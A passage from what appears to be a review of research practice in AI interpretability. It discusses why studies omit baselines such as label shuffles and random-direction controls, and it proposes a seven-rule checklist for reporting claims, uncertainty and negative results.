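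Suh and colleagues also found little sign that researchers who know the advice are more likely to follow it. Eleven of the 253 papers in their sample cited an earlier study that had criticised the lack of testing with people. Six of the 11 included such a test, about the same share as among all the relevant papers. Eleven papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Why baselines may be missing

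Baselines vary widely in the time and computation they need. The chance level for motif overlap is a one-line formula, and Han and Kim's check for a broken masking test takes a single run of the model. Shuffling the labels for a linear probe only requires refitting a small classifier. The conditional permutation test in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* adds 790 probe fits to every test. Training new SAEs takes longer still, though Noël trained six for a small model in about four hours on one consumer graphics card. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that expense and delay discourage user studies. The same obstacles may explain why researchers don't retrain a large system, but they are a poor explanation for omitting a label shuffle.

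Publication incentives could explain why papers omit even baselines that are easy to run, because a positive result becomes a negative one if a random direction works as well as the learned one. The large share of papers with new methods and the few reported failures in genomics are consistent with this explanation. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that negative results and replications often don't fit into papers and end up scattered across forums, social media and private messages, and they propose a public platform to collect them. But none of the audits tests whether incentives cause researchers to omit baselines, and a method's failure to beat a baseline can itself be the subject of a paper.

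Some researchers may not know which check to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Thirteen had used "sanity checks", which may or may not have included a random baseline. The sample was small and self-selected, so these numbers can't be generalised to the whole field.

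Many claims also don't need every control. A developer who only wants a working alarm, for example, doesn't need a random-direction baseline. Counting every missing baseline as a fault would therefore exaggerate the problem. A fair count would first classify what each paper claims, then check its full text, appendices and code for the baseline that the claim requires. If a required baseline isn't reported, readers can't assess the claim, even if the researchers ran the comparison privately.

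### A checklist for reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, which researchers should report with their uncertainty and test against explicit alternatives. Lan and colleagues add rules about the choice of examples and about causal claims. The routing audit shows what else researchers need to check when they claim that a signal adds information. Their proposals and findings combine into seven rules:

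1. State the claim, how you will measure success, and which baseline could prove the claim wrong.
2. Run the whole analysis on that baseline, including any search for the best layer or unit, and report both results.
3. Report how much the result varies with the data, the random starting point and the main settings.
4. Use all the cases or a random sample of them, and report failures as well as successes.
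5. If you claim that the model uses the information, change the activations and measure the effect on its behaviour.
6. If you claim that a signal adds information, select the probes by the same measure you use to compare them. Then repeat the comparison on artificial labels that you generated without using the signal.
7. Before you treat a negative result as evidence that a signal adds nothing, implant a signal of known strength and report how often your test detects it.

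The last two rules apply to fewer papers than the others. A paper that claims only that a fixed confidence score is linked to correctness may need just a shuffled baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that required disclosures could become boilerplate. Asking for the baseline's actual score makes this harder, because a general statement about the importance of controls would not satisfy the rule. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimum requirements, stay open to revision, and not serve as a final verdict on a study's quality. The routing audit supports their case for revision, because an early checklist might well have required a comparison with shuffled routing scores, which proved unreliable as a control in the audit.
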